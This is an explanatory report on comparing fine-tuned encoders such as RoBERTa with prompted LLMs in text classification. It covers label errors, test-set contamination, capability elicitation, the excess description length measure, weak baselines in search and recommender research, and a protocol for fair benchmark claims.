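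Correcting test labels has changed model rankings in image recognition. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) ranked 34 models. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers removed mislabelled images from the test, but it changed drastically when they scored the models only on the mislabelled images, using corrected labels. Smaller models tended to beat larger ones on those images. One of the researchers' explanations is that the larger models had fitted errors in the training labels. Because all 34 had trained on labels from the same dataset, the result bears on the risk that fine-tuned models of any size fit label errors, but not on how prompted LLMs would compare.

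### Test sets that the LLM has already seen

Contamination means a model's training data contained the test items or their labels. Most standard datasets have been on the web for years, and the companies behind the strongest LLMs don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look in a model's behaviour for signs that it memorised the test data.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested for leaked data by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to finish test items. One prompt named the dataset and the part of it the item came from, gave the label and the beginning of the text, and told the model to complete the text exactly. A second prompt asked for a completion without naming the dataset. One item began with a dog chasing a cat up a tree. GPT-4 produced the dataset's next sentence word for word when the prompt named the dataset, and a different sentence about the cat when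 it didn't.

"Time Travel in LLMs" tested ten items from each split of seven datasets and counted a split as contaminated if the model reproduced one item exactly or two almost exactly. A separately prompted GPT-4 judged the matches and agreed with human judges in at least 92% of cases. As a check, GPT-3.5 was trained on data it had shown no sign of having seen, and the method detected the contamination. The paper's main finding for text classification was that GPT-4 had been trained on test items from AG News.

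Even so, GPT-4 scored only 84.62% on AG News from a prompt without examples in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, ten points below RoBERTa. A model can memorize a news story without memorizing which of four labels someone gave it, and a prompt that asks only for a label may not elicit what the model memorized.

A test that finds no leaked data is weaker evidence than one that finds some. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that the statistical signs that a model has seen a text can be faint in modern LLMs, and that small changes of wording can alter the test's result. Leaked test items can also raise scores without being exact copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which masked or altered versions of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same field.

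Bezerra and Amancio used another test for memorization. They gave LLMs only information about the citing and cited papers, such as abstracts or author lists, and withheld the sentence containing the citation. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with citation count (at most 0.04 in absolute value), though models that were recalling well-known papers should have done better on highly cited ones. This makes that kind of recall unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the models had seen the datasets' labels.

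Leaked labels would raise the LLM's score but not the encoder's, so contamination should favour the LLM. BERT did train on Wikipedia, the source of the DBPedia texts, but it saw no DBPedia labels there. When an encoder beats a prompted LLM on an old public dataset, as on AG News, a leak can't explain the result and may have narrowed the lead. When the LLM wins, as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on IMDB, some of its lead may come from memorised test data. Testing on new reviews would only partly show how much, because an encoder trained on old reviews can also lose accuracy when the texts change.

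## What these comparisons can show about progress in language models

People cite an encoder's lead over an LLM as evidence that language models have improved less than their makers say. Even if the scores are accurate, how well they support that claim depends on what else differed between the two models and on how an earlier LLM would have done on the same test.

### Two kinds of model and two ways to use them

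A developer can use either kind of model with or without training it on the task's labels, which gives four combinations. The table shows the accuracy of each on the twenty newsgroups, mostly from experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The figure for the encoder that hasn't been trained on the labels is the chance level for 20 labels, because its new output layer starts with random weights.

| Model | Not trained on the task | Trained on the task's labels |
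|---|---|---|
| Encoder (RoBERTa-large) | about 5 | 88.1 |
| LLM (Llama 3 8B) | 52.2 | 91.6 |

The usual comparison sets the trained encoder against the prompted LLM, which are in opposite corners of the table. The encoder wins by 35.9 points, although Llama is ahead in both columns. The score of the trained Llama splits this gap into two parts:

88.1 − 52.2 = (91.6 − 52.2) + (88.1 − 91.6) = 39.4 − 3.5

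Training on the labels adds 39.4 points to the gap, and the choice of model reduces it by 3.5. The pattern was similar on the 60 voice-assistant intents, where the gap of 28.4 points is 28.9 from training minus 0.5 from the choice of model. Even a comparison within the right-hand column doesn't isolate architecture, because this Llama has more than 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. Isolating it requires models of matched size, such as the pairs that Weller and colleagues trained.

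An encoder trained on a related task can do better than guessing without the new task's labels. For example, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another can judge whether a customer's message implies "this is about a refund". Ibrahim and Zaki tested systems of this type along with other open decision systems, and all of them had lower median scores than the best LLMs.

Scherp and colleagues call the line between small and large language models arbitrary and come to regard fine-tuning as the main distinction. On that view, when small models are reported to beat large ones, it usually means that fine-tuned models beat prompted ones. Researchers can't always test a fine-tuned large model, because the owner of a closed model decides whether outsiders may fine-tune it. Beno was able to fine-tune GPT-4o mini, and it beat the best encoder in the study by about four points.

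### Why a prompted score is a lower bound

If a model gets 80% of a test right with one prompt, it can score at least about 80%, and a better prompt might raise its score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that success on a task proves an ability and sets a lower bound on what a system can do. Failure proves much less, because the testers may have used the model badly.

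When a prompted LLM beats a well-trained encoder, the result shows that the model is good enough for the task, but a loss shows only that this prompt wasn't enough. Gunes and colleagues found that changing the prompt can move a score by more than ten points, so a five-point loss is weak evidence of the model's limit.

A prompted model's score is a lower bound on its ability only if the test items did not leak into its training data and the prompt was not chosen for its score on the test texts. Otherwise, the score can exceed the model's real ability. An encoder's score is also a lower bound, since a better learning rate can raise it by a couple of points.

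People who test AI models for dangerous abilities worry more about underestimating a model than people who compare classifiers do, because an underestimate could lead them to release something unsafe. Their term for bringing out a model's full ability is capability elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target as the score a model would probably reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting or extra computing time as a motivated bad actor would use. It includes fine-tuning partly because anyone who obtains a model's weights can fine-tune away its safeguards.

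*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques for improving a model's performance. They include prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, and software that lets a model refine its work in steps or debate with copies of itself, but the list doesn't mention fine-tuning. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Llama's result on the newsgroups would be 91.6 by Google DeepMind's definition, but 52.2 plus whatever better prompting adds by the institute's list. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves open how much effort is enough, since there will always be some way to raise a score further.

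### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches one

Counting the fine-tuned score as the model's ability raises another problem, because training may have put the ability there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the labels:

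EDL = Σ ℓ(i) − n · L

Here ℓ(i) is the model's loss on training example *i* just before it learns from that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the average loss of the finished model on new texts. Measured in bits, the loss is the length of the message needed to encode the right label using the model's predictions. The sum is therefore the number of bits needed to encode all the labels in order, and subtracting n · L removes the part that stays unpredictable after training.

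Suppose that two models start by guessing among four labels, which costs 2 bits per label, and both end with a loss of 0.5 bits after 100 examples. One reaches its final level after 10 examples and the other after 60 (the figures are invented):

| Model | Cost of the labels during training | Cost at the final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 × 2 + 90 × 0.5 = 65 bits | 50 bits | 15 bits |
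| Slow | 60 × 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 140 bits | 50 bits | 90 bits |

Two models could have identical accuracy before and after training, but if one learned faster, it needed much less information from the labels, which suggests that it already had most of the ability. This measure of how much a model learns from the labels also depends on the training settings, so a badly chosen learning rate could make a model seem to lack an ability it has. Donoway and colleagues develop the measure with proofs and toy examples. Researchers who fine-tune an LLM could calculate it from losses they normally record.

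A labelling convention can carry very little information and still affect the score a lot. If a model assigns equal probability to "delivery" and "refund" for messages about the shop's empty boxes, the first labelled example provides 1 bit of information, and in the ideal case later examples add none. That bit could decide the label of every such message in the test. The model would have learned a fact about the shop, but this would hardly improve its ability to understand language.

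Some of Llama's 39-point gain on the newsgroups was probably of this kind, since the dataset spreads posts about religion across groups that a reader can't always tell apart by meaning. A score that reflected what Llama could do before anyone trained it on the task would probably fall between 52.2 and 91.6.

### Weak baselines in search and recommendation

Researchers in other fields have found that a series of reported improvements can add up to no progress. In search, the standard tests come from TREC, a programme in which research groups run the same queries on the same documents. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC collections between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many statistically significant, but there was little sign that search had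 improved over the decade. The baselines often scored below the median system from the original TREC event.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a shorter paper on the same survey by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, reports that the 108 papers used 83 variants of 11 collections, which made the lack of progress hard to notice. On one collection, the free search engine Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. One exception was a web search task from 2003, on which scores kept rising. Armstrong and colleagues argue that even a significant gain over a poor baseline shouldn't be enough for publication, because the new technique may add nothing to a good system.

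In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found the same problem in recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They looked at 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce the results of only seven. They then tuned several simple methods, trying 35 settings for each, and six of the seven neural methods failed to beat them consistently. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method.

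The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but its lead over a well-tuned linear model was at most about 5% and disappeared on some measures. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), reports that simple methods can outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

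Weak baselines spread from paper to paper. Researchers adopted one neural recommender as a baseline, although simple methods did better on one of its two datasets and a linear model did better on the other. Each later neural method that beat it then looked like an advance. Scherp and colleagues describe a similar habit in text classification. Once a paper's method narrowly beats BERT, later papers leave out encoders and compare their methods only with that one.

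The graph networks TextSSL, GLTC and MHGAT scored 70.59, 71.82 and 72.88 on ohsumed. A table of these scores alone would suggest steady progress, but a well-tuned BERT beat all three.

*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) made the same criticism of research on neural search. On a standard collection of news articles, Lin tuned an older method that adds related words to the query and got an average precision of 0.2973. The best neural models in two recent papers scored 0.2971 and 0.272. Lin suspected that researchers put less effort into tuning their baselines because a strong baseline shrinks the improvement they can report.

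A year later Lin withdrew the complaint in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), because BERT had since come out and clearly improved search. The criticism of the earlier papers was still sound, but it was a poor predictor of how well later neural models would do. BERT is now the baseline that newer models have to beat.

In comparisons of encoders with LLMs, either side can be the weak one. RoBERTa scored near chance on three of the social science tasks, which made the LLMs look better. A prompt that never named the politician in question made LLMs appear very poor at judging stance.

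### Four yardsticks for the years since 2023

Progress can be measured by a model's rank, its distance from a tuned baseline, its score on a fixed set of texts, or the number of labels an encoder needs to match it. The first three can be compared directly on the social science tests. The table uses the scores of GPT-4 in 2023 and of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the LLM with the highest median score in 2026, on the 14 tasks where RoBERTa-large scored clearly above chance. The last row comes from separate studies of TREC's question types by Pecher and colleagues and by Iqbal and colleagues.

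| Yardstick | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the LLM ranks above RoBERTa | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Median gap to RoBERTa, in macro-F1 | 31.8 points behind | 4.2 points behind |
| Median macro-F1 on the same texts | 46.3 | 67.3 |
| Labels an encoder needs to match or pass the model | 30 (2024) | 1,000 to 2,500 |

**Rank** makes the change look smallest. RoBERTa's large lead on the political leaning of news articles nearly vanished, but it still ranked first. In a ranking, Gemini's half-point lead on misleading headlines counts as much as its 22.6-point lead on word meanings. A leaderboard also includes only the systems that someone has entered. The review's single-label table has no prompted model newer than GPT-3.5, so anyone relying on it would conclude that prompting had not improved since 2023.

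**The gap to a tuned baseline** shrinks as an LLM improves, even if the LLM still scores lower, but it also changes whenever the baseline does. Adding back the three tasks on which RoBERTa failed would cut the 2023 gap from 31.8 points to 21.0, with no change in any LLM. A newer encoder might widen the gap again. Researchers should therefore say how they tuned the baseline and how old it is.

Comparing LLMs' scores on the same texts is the most direct way to measure whether they have improved, because it doesn't involve an encoder. But GPT-4 probably lost many points in 2023 by giving unusable answers, so part of the 21-point rise may reflect better-formatted answers. The test data has also had three more years to enter the later model's training data, and scores can't rise much once they approach the limit set by errors in the labels.

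**The break-even point** translates a score into something developers pay for. It also stretches as the LLM approaches the encoder's best score. Suppose an encoder trained on *m* labelled texts scores 90 − 60/√m. It matches an LLM with a score of *S* when

m = [60 / (90 − S)]²

With these invented figures, the break-even point rises as follows:

| LLM's score | Labels the encoder needs |
|---|---|
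| 70 | 9 |
| 80 | 36 |
| 85 | 144 |
| 88 | 900 |
| 89 | 3,600 |
| 90 | never matches |

An encoder needs four times as many labels to raise its score from 70 to 80, and four times as many again to raise it from 88 to 89. A large increase in the break-even point can therefore come from a one-point gain by the prompted model or from a slightly weaker encoder. The two TREC studies also used different methods, so the rise in the break-even point from 30 to over 1,000 labels is only a rough indication of progress.

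Leaked data can also move the break-even point. Pecher and colleagues found that the large models were much more competitive on datasets they had probably been trained on, such as SNIPS for Llama 3. Pecher and colleagues estimated the break-even point at 100 examples in the whole training set, but Scherp and colleagues cite it as 100 per class. For DBPedia, which has 14 classes, 100 per class would mean 1,400 labels, while the measured break-even point with the best zero-shot prompt was 40.

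### Two readings of the same scores

Text classification results can be read as evidence that progress in language models has been overstated. Fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model that runs on one ordinary graphics card, still beats each of 19 LLMs from 2026 on 9 of 17 social science tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the main finding from 2023, that zero-shot models don't replace trained classifiers, still holds after three years of better models. The history of weak baselines is another reason for suspicion, since whole fields have reported improvements for years without making real progress.

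These scores show that the largest model isn't the best tool for every language task. But an encoder's lead at one point in time doesn't show that LLMs have stopped improving. Search researchers found stagnation in their field by comparing scores across years, and the same kind of comparison for LLMs shows large gains.

The other reading is that nearly matching a supervised model without any labels is itself a great deal of progress. RoBERTa needed separate training for each task, on examples that people had labelled. Gemini 3.8 Flash did every task as a single model, with a question written in 2023 and no examples, and on half of the 14 tasks it beat RoBERTa or came within three points of it. On this reading, the tests have mostly measured how well each model knows the annotators' rules.

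Defenders of this reading add that scores on tasks with fixed labels are weak evidence about reasoning or about agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. R8 is an extreme case, because a classifier that only counts words and short phrases gets 97% of it right, leaving a better model almost no room to score higher. On tasks where a model can use tools and correct itself, the AI Security Institute's techniques can improve results as much as several times more training compute would. On classification, Guo and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning typically improved large models' scores by only 1% to 3%, which makes it a poor test of reasoning.

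The ceiling argument doesn't apply to every task, though. On empathy, the LLMs scored far below RoBERTa, so they had plenty of room to improve. An LLM that can't recover what a group of annotators meant by "strong exploration" is limited for anyone who needs those labels, even if it does well on other tasks. Neither an LLM's win on sentiment nor its loss on topic labels shows how well it reasons.

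The second reading better fits the evidence about change over time, and the first is right about a narrower question, whether prompting can now replace training. The two conflict only when someone argues that LLMs in general have made little progress because an encoder scores higher, or that nobody needs encoders because LLMs have improved in general.

### A protocol for a fair claim

A researcher who wants to claim that one kind of model beats the other, or that LLMs have caught up, could follow these steps:

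1. Say which of the four combinations each score belongs to, and fine-tune the LLM too where its owner allows it. If that isn't possible, limit the claim to the prompted model.
2. Give both sides a comparable effort, and publish it: the learning rates tried for the encoder, and the prompts and reasoning settings tried for the LLM. Include the annotators' guidelines in the prompt if they exist.
3. Keep the simple baselines in the table, including a tuned encoder and a classifier based on word counts, even if an earlier paper has already beaten them.
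4. Count every label used, including those for tuning the encoder and for choosing demonstrations, and give the total as well as the number per class.
5. Choose models and prompts on separate validation texts. Ibrahim and Zaki registered their tasks, hypotheses and analysis before the main test and listed their later departures from the plan, which makes it harder to pick the winner afterwards.
6. Test the lead on paired answers, and compare it with the effect of trivial changes. When Ibrahim and Zaki added one line about confidence to their prompts, accuracy typically moved by 1.7 points up or down, so a one-point lead means little.
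7. For a claim about progress, run the old and new models on the same texts with the same scoring. Release each model's answers, because commercial models disappear and nobody can rerun them later.
8. Word the claim to match the test. "Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted without examples in September 2026, scored 82.6 on the political leaning of news articles, and RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned in 2023, scored 85.1" is a fair claim. "Encoders understand politics better than LLMs" is not.
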